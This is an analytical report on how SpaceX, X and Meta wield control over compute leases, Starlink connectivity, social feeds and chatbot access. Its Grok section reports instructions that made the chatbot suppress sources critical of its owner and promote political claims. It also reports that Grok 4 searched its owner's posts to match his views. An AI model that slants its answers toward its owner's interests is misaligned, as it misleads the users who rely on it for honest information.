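A compute lease is a contract under which an AI developer rents computing capacity. SpaceX signed its first large leases with Anthropic in May 2026 and with Google in June. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay much more than the $1.25 billion a month stated in SpaceX's original prospectus. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings, and *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) describes the lease to Google.

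| Lease | Monthly rent | Length | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | To May 2029 | After the first three months |
| Anthropic, October terms (two agreements) | About $3.1 billion, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity | Into 2029 | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | After 31 December 2026 |

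Over their full terms, Anthropic's arrangement is worth up to $120.5 billion and Google's about $30.4 billion. Google's contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips. It allowed Google to leave, or to take fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX missed a 30 September delivery deadline and the one-month grace period that followed.

Either side could end these contracts before their stated terms run out. Google's lease could end around the end of March 2027, and Anthropic's two agreements in early April and at the end of May. Elon Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. When the US securities regulator asked why SpaceX had not filed the contracts publicly, the company replied that it did not substantially depend on them, partly because either side could leave. It added that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or used for its own models.

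SpaceX's third-quarter accounts make that reply harder to accept. One customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of the company's revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX is right that demand for AI chips is high, but if it lost that customer, it would still have to replace a third of its revenue.

Losing the leases would hurt Anthropic as well. It would have 90 days to find the same capacity elsewhere, while many other companies are looking for it too. The move should be easier than OpenAI's was in 2019, because Anthropic already uses several clouds and many of them rent out Nvidia chips. SpaceX may also want the capacity for itself. It told investors in May that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents (quoted in Willison, 2026).

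### Whether cutting off a rival would pay

Economists use a simple sum to test whether a supplier gains from foreclosure. The supplier loses the rent its tenant was paying, but some of the tenant's customers may switch to the supplier's own product. Cutting off the tenant pays if

*s × m > R*

where *s* is the share of the tenant's customers who switch to the landlord's AI, *m* is the monthly profit the landlord would make if all of them switched, and *R* is the monthly rent it loses, after counting any rent from a new tenant.

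For SpaceX and Anthropic, *R* starts at $3.1 billion. Estimating *m* takes more guesswork. Anthropic expected revenue of about $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute*, or about $3.6 billion a month. The higher rent begins later in the year. If revenue has nearly doubled by then, to $7 billion a month, and SpaceX would keep half of each extra dollar after paying to serve the customer, *m* is $3.5 billion. If a tenth of Anthropic's customers switched to Grok, SpaceX would gain $350 million a month and lose $3.1 billion.

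| Assumptions | Monthly gain | Monthly rent lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent switch, and the capacity stays empty | $0.35 billion | $3.10 billion | Loses $2.75 billion |
| 90 per cent switch, and the capacity stays empty | $3.15 billion | $3.10 billion | Gains $0.05 billion |
| 10 per cent switch, and a new tenant pays 90 per cent of the old rent | $0.35 billion | $0.31 billion | Gains $0.04 billion |
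| The same, but Google also leaves and SpaceX cannot fill its space | $0.35 billion | $1.23 billion | Loses $0.88 billion |

Finding a new tenant makes the biggest difference to whether SpaceX would break even. About 89 per cent of Anthropic's customers would have to choose Grok if the capacity stayed empty, but only 9 per cent if a new tenant paid 90 per cent of the old rent. SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity, which therefore also implies that it could afford to lose Anthropic. Finding a tenant might take time, though, and two empty months would cost $6.2 billion. Recovering that at $350 million a month would take about a year and a half, even if the new tenant then paid the full rent.

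Probably only a small share of Anthropic's customers would switch to Grok. Anthropic could keep many of them by moving work to its other suppliers, and those who left could choose ChatGPT or Gemini instead. If another AI developer rented the chips Anthropic had used, it might use them to win those customers. However, SpaceX has bought Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, which Gerut lists among the sources of SpaceX's AI growth. Programmers are among Anthropic's most important customers, so owning Cursor could make it easier for SpaceX to attract them.

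The gain also depends on the profit margin. Anthropic expected an operating profit of about 5 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter. If SpaceX earned the same margin on new customers, the gain in the first row would fall to $35 million a month. A margin of half is a reasonable assumption if SpaceX would pay to develop Grok with or without those customers, but it would be too high if winning them required a much better model.

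For now, SpaceX probably does better by keeping Anthropic as a customer. According to Lange, Musk told investors that training Grok might take about 10 per cent of SpaceX's computing, which leaves a great deal to rent out. SpaceX might reconsider if Grok became much more popular, or if chips became so scarce that other companies were eager to take over the lease.

By the same calculation, small tenants are more at risk. Suppose a start-up sells AI software to accountants and pays its cloud provider $1 million a month. If the provider could earn $8 million a month from the start-up's customers, only an eighth of them would need to switch to replace the lost payments. A provider with its own accounting assistant might well attract that many, particularly if the start-up had no second supplier. Anthropic's large payments partly protect it. A profitable software company that spends little on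 computing lacks that protection, although a lawsuit or public complaint might still deter its provider.

A cloud provider can also profit from threatening to cut off a customer. Carl Shapiro used this reasoning in the Time Warner case, arguing that the possibility of a blackout would raise the price of television channels. If SpaceX expected to lose little by cutting off Anthropic, it could ask for a higher price in 2027, and Anthropic might pay it. American courts would probably not treat either a higher price or 90 days' notice as an illegal refusal to deal.

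### The EU's cloud investigations

The EU's Digital Markets Act did not bind any cloud service until December 2026. Cloud companies mostly sign contracts with businesses, so their users are hard to count against the act's thresholds. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, puts Amazon Web Services (AWS) at around 28 per cent of the world cloud market, Microsoft's Azure at 21 per cent and Google Cloud at 14 per cent.

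On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers even though they fell short of those thresholds, and a third into whether the act's rules suit cloud computing. In June 2026 the Commission said in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Businesses were choosing a cloud partly for the models it offered, and AWS and Azure were keeping much of the extra demand. If that is right, investing in an AI developer can strengthen a cloud company's position even among customers who have little interest in the investment.

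The European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026. It based its decision on their size, their lead of nearly two decades, and technical features that make it hard to switch to another provider (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. Faisal's *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court and Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud.

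AWS and Azure will have to let customers switch between the software services they reach through the cloud, and give them continuous access to their data so they can move it elsewhere. The act's ban on using business customers' private data to compete with them also seems to address one of the FTC staff's concerns. The ban should stop Amazon or Microsoft from studying a competing developer's usage to plan their own models, if regulators can detect the practice.

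The act gives less protection to customers whose provider cuts them off. It requires fair terms of access to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to cloud services. Parler could have used the portability rules to keep an up-to-date copy of its data with another provider, which would have shortened its time offline, but Amazon could still have suspended the account. The rules also would not have let Microsoft ignore sanctions. The act does not affect SpaceX's leases, because the Commission has not designated SpaceX for cloud services.

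The third investigation is still open and could lead to changes that narrow some of those gaps. It covers one-sided contract terms, bundling, and how well different clouds work together, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission could propose changes to the rules when the investigation ends. A minimum notice period would have helped Parler and Nayara, though it would need exceptions for hacked accounts and for customers a company is legally barred from serving.

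## Starlink's decisions about who gets service, 2022 to early 2026

A satellite operator can disable a customer's account, as a cloud company can, but it can also limit service by place, device or speed. SpaceX has used all of these controls on Starlink since 2022. Some of its decisions followed a government's request, and others went against a government's wishes. In at least one case, according to people who knew of the order, Elon Musk personally told engineers to cut off service to part of a war zone.

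### How SpaceX controls a connection

A Starlink customer buys a terminal, which is a dish with its own radio and computer, and pays a subscription to connect it. The terminal needs its location before it can find a satellite, and it normally gets this from GPS, according to Supercluster. Each terminal also has an identity number tied to a customer's account, so SpaceX can check who is connecting and from where.

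Satellites aim their radio beams at cells, patches of ground about 20 km across. Up to 128 beams can serve one cell, and SpaceX keeps secret how it assigns them, according to *Toward Pseudorange-Based PNT with Starlink* (2026). Because the satellites move so fast, the network moves each user to a new one every 15 seconds (*Near-realtime Earth Observation Via Starlink LEO Satellite Constellation* (2025)), and SpaceX's software makes each assignment.

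SpaceX can stop serving certain cells or refuse service to any terminal inside a boundary, which engineers call geofencing. It can close an account, which disconnects every terminal on it, or block a single stolen dish by its identity number. Because the network can track a terminal's position, SpaceX can also cut off terminals that move faster than a set speed, such as those on flying drones, without affecting those on parked trucks.

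A buyer therefore owns the terminal but not the connection. By mid-2025 Poland had bought about 25,000 terminals for Ukraine and was paying their subscriptions, at a total cost of about $89 million, but it could not have kept any of them online if SpaceX had cut off service. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, contrasts this with buying a tank, which an army still has even if the maker withholds spare parts.

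### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, a deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. SpaceX had already discussed Ukraine with American officials before the war, which must have helped, but few public agencies could have acted as quickly. Starlink kept the army and parts of the government running, and Vadym Prystaiko, then Ukraine's ambassador to Britain, later said that "the whole state was preserved."

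By September, Ukraine was retaking territory, and the edge of Starlink's coverage began to affect the fighting. In a 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea to stop Ukrainian sea drones from attacking Russia's fleet at Sevastopol. Musk denied this, saying that there had been no coverage to turn off and that he had refused an emergency request to provide it. Isaacson conceded the point in stages over a weekend and took responsibility for the error (Fortune, 2023).

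The *Washington Post* also corrected the extract it had published from the book. According to the correction, reproduced in Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access*, Musk had "already disabled" coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast before the attack. That differs slightly from Musk's version. If SpaceX once covered that strip of sea and then stopped, it made an earlier decision that nobody has explained.

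Musk argued that helping to sink the fleet would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He pointed to Starlink's terms of service and said that refusing a request was "meaningfully different" from changing the service to thwart Ukraine (Firstpost). He later added that American sanctions on Crimea barred SpaceX from switching on service there without the government's approval. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied that the surviving ships had then fired missiles at Ukrainian cities and killed civilians. Musk's distinction matters for judging his conduct, since most suppliers may decline to expand a service, but it did not change the harm to those civilians.

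In Kherson, by contrast, troops lost a service they were already using. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered coverage cut in Kherson and other Russian-held areas on about 30 September 2022 (republished in Insurance Journal, 2025). Three people who knew of the order said he gave it to a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian positions lost contact and artillery crews struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, although Ukraine later retook the town. One witness said the outage lasted several hours, while another said it lasted several days.

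SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. Musk did not respond to Reuters, but in March 2025 he had written about cutting off Ukraine: "We would never do such a thing."

The evidence that service failed is strong, because named people who were in the area described it, but the evidence about the cause depends on three anonymous sources. There could be an innocent explanation: if SpaceX was already blocking Russian-held territory, as it was near Crimea, advancing troops could have crossed a boundary that nobody had updated. One witness, the drone specialist Maryna Tsirkun, said the signal disappeared as troops moved forward, which is consistent with this. But the three sources said that before the order, coverage had reached all the way to Ukraine's pre-invasion border with Russia. If they are right, that rules out the innocent explanation.

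The sources believed that Musk feared a Russian nuclear strike. Some American officials shared that fear, and Musk had been talking to the Biden administration for weeks, but Reuters did not report that anyone in government asked for the cut. Ukrainian officials who made panicked calls to the Pentagon got few explanations. On this evidence, the company made the decision itself.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to keep Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks, because it had never intended the service for offensive use. A few months later, the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine.

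Later accounts often confuse Crimea with Kherson. The Insider's *No connection*, published in 2026, still says that Musk's company turned off service for naval drones near Crimea. In November 2026, members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) wrote to Musk about that autumn's limits on Ukraine's service. They mentioned earlier restrictions "near Crimea" but cited the Reuters article about Kherson.

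### Brazil, 2024

Starlink's dispute with Brazil began as a dispute with X, which Musk owned separately from SpaceX at the time. Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, had ordered X to suspend several accounts during investigations linked to an attack on the country's congress. X refused and withdrew its legal representatives from Brazil. In late August 2024, Moraes ordered internet providers to block X. He also froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to cover X's fines, which had passed $3 million.

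Starlink appealed, arguing that it had no part in the case against X. Another justice, Cristiano Zanin, rejected the appeal, Fortune (2024) reported. Starlink then told the telecommunications regulator informally that it would not block X while its money was frozen. Starlink had more than 200,000 customers in Brazil, who could have kept using X after others lost access. On 3 September it agreed to block X but still called the freeze illegal (ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*). About a week later, Moraes had 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) transferred from X's and Starlink's frozen accounts to the treasury, then unfroze them (JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024)).

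Starlink itself chose to refuse to block X, and a court made it comply. Starlink had a reasonable complaint about the freeze on its accounts, because it had not broken the orders that led to the fines. The court answered that X and Starlink formed a "de facto economic group" and were jointly liable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Supreme Court Decision Lifting Blocking of Starlink and X Accounts*.

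Of these cases, Brazil shows most clearly that cross-ownership mattered. Moraes could put pressure on X through Starlink because both had the same owner. Starlink risked its position in Brazil in a fight that an independent satellite company would probably have avoided. SpaceX has since acquired X, so a court trying the same thing now would find the link between the companies easier to prove.

### The outage of July 2025

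On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed around the world for several hours. SpaceX blamed an internal software problem. A Ukrainian commander wrote that the service was "down across the entire front", and reported two and a half hours later that it was back.

For a drone crew that lost its video feed, this outage was much like the one at Kherson, but nobody had decided to cut the crew off. The harm an outage does is therefore poor evidence of intent, and the troops who lost service in 2022 could not tell whether the cause was sabotage, a fault or something else. The location of the lost service is better evidence. A fault in the central software tends to affect everyone, whereas a cut that follows the edges of particular cells usually needs an instruction, although a mistake in a coverage map could look the same. SpaceX's own records would normally show whether a cut was deliberate, but outsiders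 cannot see them.

A legal ban on arbitrary disconnection would not have prevented the July outage, but a second network would have kept some units connected. Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, had made that argument in April. In peacetime a buyer wants the best product at the best price, he said, but in wartime "you want duplicated systems", and Poland pays for several.

### Myanmar's scam centres, 2025

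Criminal groups near Myanmar's border with Thailand run large compounds where workers, some of them trafficked, defraud people abroad online. In 2025 Thailand cut off the compounds' power and internet. Starlink dishes then appeared on many of the compounds' roofs, according to an AFP investigation summarised in The Daily Star's *SpaceX 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink kits in Myanmar scam centres*.

In October 2025, after politicians and others had called for action, a Starlink vice-president, Lauren Dreyer, announced that the company had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. She cited its acceptable use policy and "applicable law". Starlink has no licence there. Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, in the same week and seized only 30 terminals (Arab News' *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers* (2025)).

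SpaceX could disable the terminals from California, while the army could not, or did not want to, shut them down on the ground. Advance notice would have given the scammers time to prepare. But Dreyer described the terminals as being "in the vicinity" of suspected centres, so SpaceX may also have disconnected some neighbours uninvolved in fraud. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* noted that even the timing of the shutdown was unclear.

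### Iran's shutdowns

Iran has never licensed Starlink, but Iranians smuggle in the terminals. In 2023 Iran's government complained to the Radio Regulations Board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. International rules forbid operating a transmitter without a licence from the country it is in. The Board sided with Iran. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records the Board's repeated requests to Norway and the United States, the countries responsible for Starlink's filings, to have the terminals disabled.

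In 2024 the FCC replied that it was "neither required nor practicable" to turn off beams over a country, because doing so could affect service in others (Space Intel Report (2024)). This is true of beams, since a cell 20 km wide can straddle a border, but SpaceX can leave a beam on and refuse individual terminals. It had already disabled those that Iran identified. The Board also noticed that terminals inside Iran displayed a warning in English and Persian, so SpaceX could evidently tell where they were. The Board later cited Myanmar as further proof. Norway said that the rules contained no explicit requirement to act, and the United States said that the Board was exceeding its mandate. In 2026 the Board conceded that it had no power to suspend Starlink's frequencies.

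On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran's government imposed a near-total internet blackout. Five days later, people inside Iran could use Starlink for free, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Free Starlink in Iran as Internet Blackout Persists* (2026). SpaceX did not comment. The White House said President Trump and Musk had spoken about Iran, so it is unclear how much of the decision was the company's own.

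Accounts of how much this helped vary widely. Activists told the Associated Press that it greatly helped in getting news of the killings out (*Free Starlink access for Iran seen as game changer for demonstrators*, 2026), while CircleID called the service "largely useless" because of jamming and arrests. Both could be right, since there were enough terminals to send videos abroad but too few to reconnect the population. SatNews (2026) estimated that 50,000 to 100,000 terminals had been smuggled in, and Ahmad Ahmadian, an activist who helps Iranians get online, thought about half were in use. In a country of 85 million, that is one working terminal for every 1,700 to 3,400 people. Users also risked up to two years in prison for owning a terminal (Euronews, 2026).

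Iranian protesters benefited from SpaceX's freedom to apply its rules unevenly. If SpaceX had treated Iran as it treated Myanmar, where it also had no licence, it would have disconnected them. Ahmadian himself told the American broadcaster NPR (republished by Michigan Public, 2026) that he worried because the technology "depends on the whims of one individual", though he did not consider this a major problem while the US government supported the protests.

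### Russian terminals in Ukraine, early 2026

SpaceX does not officially sell Starlink in Russia, but in 2024 reports began to emerge that Russian troops were getting terminals through other countries and registering them to front men. By the end of 2025 the troops were mounting terminals on attack drones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The satellite link let operators steer the drones in real time and made the drones hard to jam. On 27 January 2026 a drone reportedly controlled this way hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

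Ukraine proposed several technical fixes to SpaceX. By 31 January, terminals in Ukraine had stopped working above a certain speed, which was 90 km/h according to The Insider, while The Record's *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones* cites a preliminary limit of about 75 km/h. Ukraine's cabinet then approved a whitelist, under which only registered terminals would work in the country. Civilians could register at a local government office and companies could register online, while soldiers used a separate military system. The Ministry of Defence warned in *Countering russian drones* that even registered terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly.

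The rules disrupted Russian forces. Pro-war Russian bloggers complained of chaos, and Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, stopped posting videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines. The effect on the ground war is less certain. Estimates of the land Ukraine retook in under a week range from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area. The Insider reports that daily combat engagements fell from 338 on 1 February to no more than 200 a day over the following week. However, the average for January and February was about 180 attacks a day, so 1 February was probably a day of unusually heavy fighting.

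Russians soon looked for ways around the whitelist. They paid Ukrainians to register terminals for them and, according to Ukrainian officials, also blackmailed the families of prisoners of war. Ukrainian hackers offered them fake registrations and used these to collect the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals.

The speed limit also harmed Ukraine, because it applied to Russian and Ukrainian drones alike. Speed restrictions disrupted Ukraine's interceptor drones in October 2026.

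### Who decided, and who could object

| Case | Who asked | Who decided | Rule cited | Chance to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2022 | Ukraine, which wanted service | Musk, who refused | Terms of service, later US sanctions | None known |
| Kherson, 2022 | Nobody, as far as is known | Musk, according to three sources; SpaceX disputes the report | None | None known |
| Brazil, 2024 | A Supreme Court justice | The court, after Starlink first refused | Court order | Starlink appealed against the freeze and lost |
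| Global outage, July 2025 | Nobody | Nobody | None | Not applicable |
| Myanmar, 2025 | Politicians and others | SpaceX | Acceptable use policy and applicable law | None announced |
| Iran, January 2026 | Activists and possibly President Trump | SpaceX, with an unclear US role | None | Iran had complained to the ITU, which could not enforce its view |
| Ukraine, early 2026 | Ukraine | Ukraine and SpaceX together | Cabinet resolution | Owners could register to regain service |

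The strongest argument for leaving these decisions to SpaceX is speed. SpaceX connected Ukraine in ten hours, and terminals on fast-moving drones stopped working four days after the attack on the train. The ITU's process had produced almost nothing for Iran in three years. American landline companies usually wait at least a month for permission to end service to a community, and a similar wait in Ukraine would have left Russian drones connected through February. A private company can also defy a government that wants to silence its citizens, as SpaceX did in Iran, where a carrier that always obeyed local law would have helped enforce the blackout.

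At Kherson the same speed meant that troops had no warning, did not know there was a decision to challenge, and had nobody to appeal to. But fast action can still be reviewed afterwards. In Brazil, Moraes froze Starlink's accounts first, and another justice considered its objection within days. Ukraine's whitelist also took effect quickly, and people it wrongly disconnected could get their service back by proving who they were. In both cases a public body had made and published the rule, but Starlink's users at Kherson and in Myanmar had nothing comparable.

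The decisions may also have given Musk leverage over Ukraine, although this is harder to show. According to Reuters, Ukrainian officials tried to charm him after the Kherson outage, and in November 2022 Fedorov publicly said he trusted Starlink. Some of this goodwill was surely sincere, since the army depended on the service and it mostly worked. But Ukraine had few alternatives, and Musk knew it. In March 2025 he wrote of Ukraine's army, "Their entire front line would collapse if I turned it off."

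## Social networks and messaging apps owned by AI developers

The owner of a social network or messaging app can influence people who stay connected, by choosing which posts they see and which AI assistants they can talk to, while the owner of a satellite network has power mainly because it can cut people off. Most of the evidence about posts comes from X, because Elon Musk controls both the network and the chatbot Grok, and because researchers have run experiments on its feed. The evidence about assistants comes mostly from WhatsApp, where Meta barred rival chatbots in January 2026.

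### How X and Grok came together

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022. In 2023 he renamed it X and founded xAI as a separate company, which released the chatbot Grok to some of X's paying subscribers that November. Grok could search posts as they appeared, which few other chatbots could do then. All X users got access in December 2024. A few months later they could tag Grok beneath a post to get a reply, and many do this to ask whether the post is true. The replies are public, so people who never chose to use a chatbot also see them.

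In March 2025 xAI acquired X in exchange for shares. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt, and said the deal would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" of the two companies. He already controlled both, and xAI was already using X's posts, so the merger changed less than its size suggests. But it gave X's other shareholders a stake in xAI, so they now profited if X's users started using Grok, xAI's chatbot. SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026.

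### Experiments on X's feed

X offers two feeds. In "For You", an algorithm chooses and ranks posts, including posts by strangers. "Following" shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks. They published the results in *Nature* as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

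Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one spent more time engaging with X, and some of their opinions shifted to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely than users who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, which means that about one user in 21 gave a different answer. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. There was no significant change in which party people supported or in how much they disliked the other side.

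Moving users off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had introduced people to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept seeing after the switch. This may explain an earlier result from Meta's platforms, where users had already spent years with the algorithm. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election and found no significant effect on their political attitudes.

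Another team changed X's feed without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used an AI model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed. Volunteers who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small, but it came from changing only the order of some posts.

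These experiments show that ranking can change opinions, but not that anyone at X set out to change them. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most replies could favour one side even if nobody designed it to. Twitter's own researchers found a similar tilt before Musk owned the company. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) used nearly two million accounts kept on a chronological feed for comparison, and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

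Evidence of intent has to come from inside the company. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl had drawn more views than Musk's, and that engineers then multiplied the ranking of Musk's posts by 1,000. If the report is right, Musk had the system changed for his own benefit, though not necessarily for a political cause. Outside measurements are harder to interpret. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* that views of Musk's posts jumped by 138 per cent around 13 July 2024. But a gunman shot at Trump that day and Musk endorsed Trump's candidacy, so more people may have wanted to read Musk's posts. French prosecutors, who can demand internal records, opened an investigation into X's algorithm in 2025 and searched its Paris offices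 in February 2026.

The *Nature* experiment also took place before Grok existed. In January 2026 X published the code of a new ranking system that uses the same model design as Grok, and said it had removed its hand-written ranking features. That could make favouritism harder to find, because a reader of the code can spot a rule that boosts one account but can't easily tell whether a trained model has learned to do the same.

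### Grok's changed instructions

A developer can change its chatbot's answers within minutes by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. Changes to Grok's instructions caused three public incidents in 2025.

| Date | Instruction | What Grok did | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Left those sources out of its answers | A new employee made the change without approval |
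| May | Give a particular response on a political topic | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts | Someone made an "unauthorized modification" that broke company policy |
| July | Be unafraid to offend, and match the tone of the post | Praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks | For about 16 hours, an update to code outside the model led Grok to echo extremist posts |

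xAI reversed each change. After the May episode it also began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised that employees would no longer be able to edit them without review. xAI's explanations could all be accurate, but outsiders have no way to check who made a change or why. Even on xAI's own account, one employee had been able to alter what Grok told millions of people about the company's owner.

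Musk has also asked for changes openly. In July 2025 Grok answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, a frequent concern of his. The *New York Times* (2025), in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left. This is better evidence of intent than the feed experiments, because Musk announced the correction beforehand. He could reply that every developer decides how its model handles contested questions, and that he was correcting a bias he saw in Grok's training data.

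Grok 4, released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. Simon Willison, a programmer who documented the behaviour, found no instruction to explain it. xAI said the model had inferred that it should match the company's views, and added an instruction against doing so. Published prompts would not have revealed this problem in advance, because the behaviour came from the model's training.

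### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

WhatsApp's business interface lets companies exchange messages with customers automatically. An airline can use it to send boarding passes, for example. AI companies used it to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way.

On 15 October 2025 Meta published new terms that barred AI providers from the interface if an AI assistant was the main thing they offered. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about its flights. Meta kept the right to decide "in its sole discretion" which companies the ban covered. The ban applied to new providers at once and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. Meta let providers that had to leave send automatic replies for three more months to direct people elsewhere.

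In its defence, Meta told Reuters that chatbots had strained systems it had not designed for them (*Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). It also made a financial argument, which *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026), a document from the Brazilian case, sets out in detail. Meta charges businesses for marketing messages, delivery updates and login codes, but not for replies sent within 24 hours of a customer's message, because it expects businesses that use the free replies to buy the other kinds as well. Chatbots send almost nothing but free replies. Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, since people could use the rivals' own apps and websites.

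The argument about money is fair, but it supports charging chatbots rather than banning them. It also shows that Meta had little to lose. SpaceX would give up a large rent if it cut off Anthropic, but Meta earned almost nothing from the chatbots it excluded and had to carry their traffic, so it could profit from the ban even if very few of the chatbots' users switched to Meta AI. The main risk to Meta was that WhatsApp might become less attractive, and Gomes reasoned that an owner with an established app and a competing assistant could accept that.

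### What Meta AI gains

Meta AI appears inside WhatsApp as a blue circle, and people in a group chat can use it by typing its name. They don't have to install another app or create another account. Once the ban took effect, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant they could use in WhatsApp.

In Brazil, Meta AI also benefits from the many mobile plans that do not count WhatsApp traffic against a customer's data allowance, a practice called zero-rating. Customers on these plans can ask Meta AI a question without using their data allowance, but may use some of it if they open a competitor's app. Gomes thought this would discourage people from switching. WhatsApp has more than 150 million users in Brazil, so even a small cost per question could affect which assistant many people choose.

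None of this proves that Meta AI would have lost to other assistants on equal terms. Some people surely prefer whichever assistant is easiest to reach. In July 2025, before Meta excluded any rivals, Italy's competition authority began examining whether Meta AI's prominence was itself an abuse.

### The orders against Meta

Italy acted first, when the Italian Competition Authority (2025) widened its investigation in November to cover the new terms. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms during the investigation because the ban might do "serious and irreparable harm" to competition (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" but exempted users with Italian phone numbers from the ban.

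In Brazil, two makers of AI assistants, LuzIA and Zapia, had complained to the competition authority, CADE, in November. CADE's investigators suspended the ban on 12 January 2026, three days before it was due to take full effect, and threatened Meta with a fine of 250,000 reais a day. Later in January, Meta persuaded a federal court to put that order on hold, which left it free to enforce the ban in Brazil for about six weeks. The court reversed itself on 3 March, and CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order the next day, according to CADE.

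Meta then let chatbots back in for a fee. Blockport's *Meta to open WhatsApp Business API to rival AI chatbots in Brazil* (2026) put the price at $0.0625 per message from 11 March. At that rate, a provider whose assistant sends a user ten replies a day would owe Meta $18.75 a month for that user, before paying for computing. That is nearly as much as the $20 OpenAI charges for a standard subscription. Meta argued that the order barred it from excluding chatbots, not from charging them, and that the fee was in line with other platforms' prices. According to CADE, the tribunal decided in April that the fee broke its order, and it kept the daily fine in place until Meta complied.

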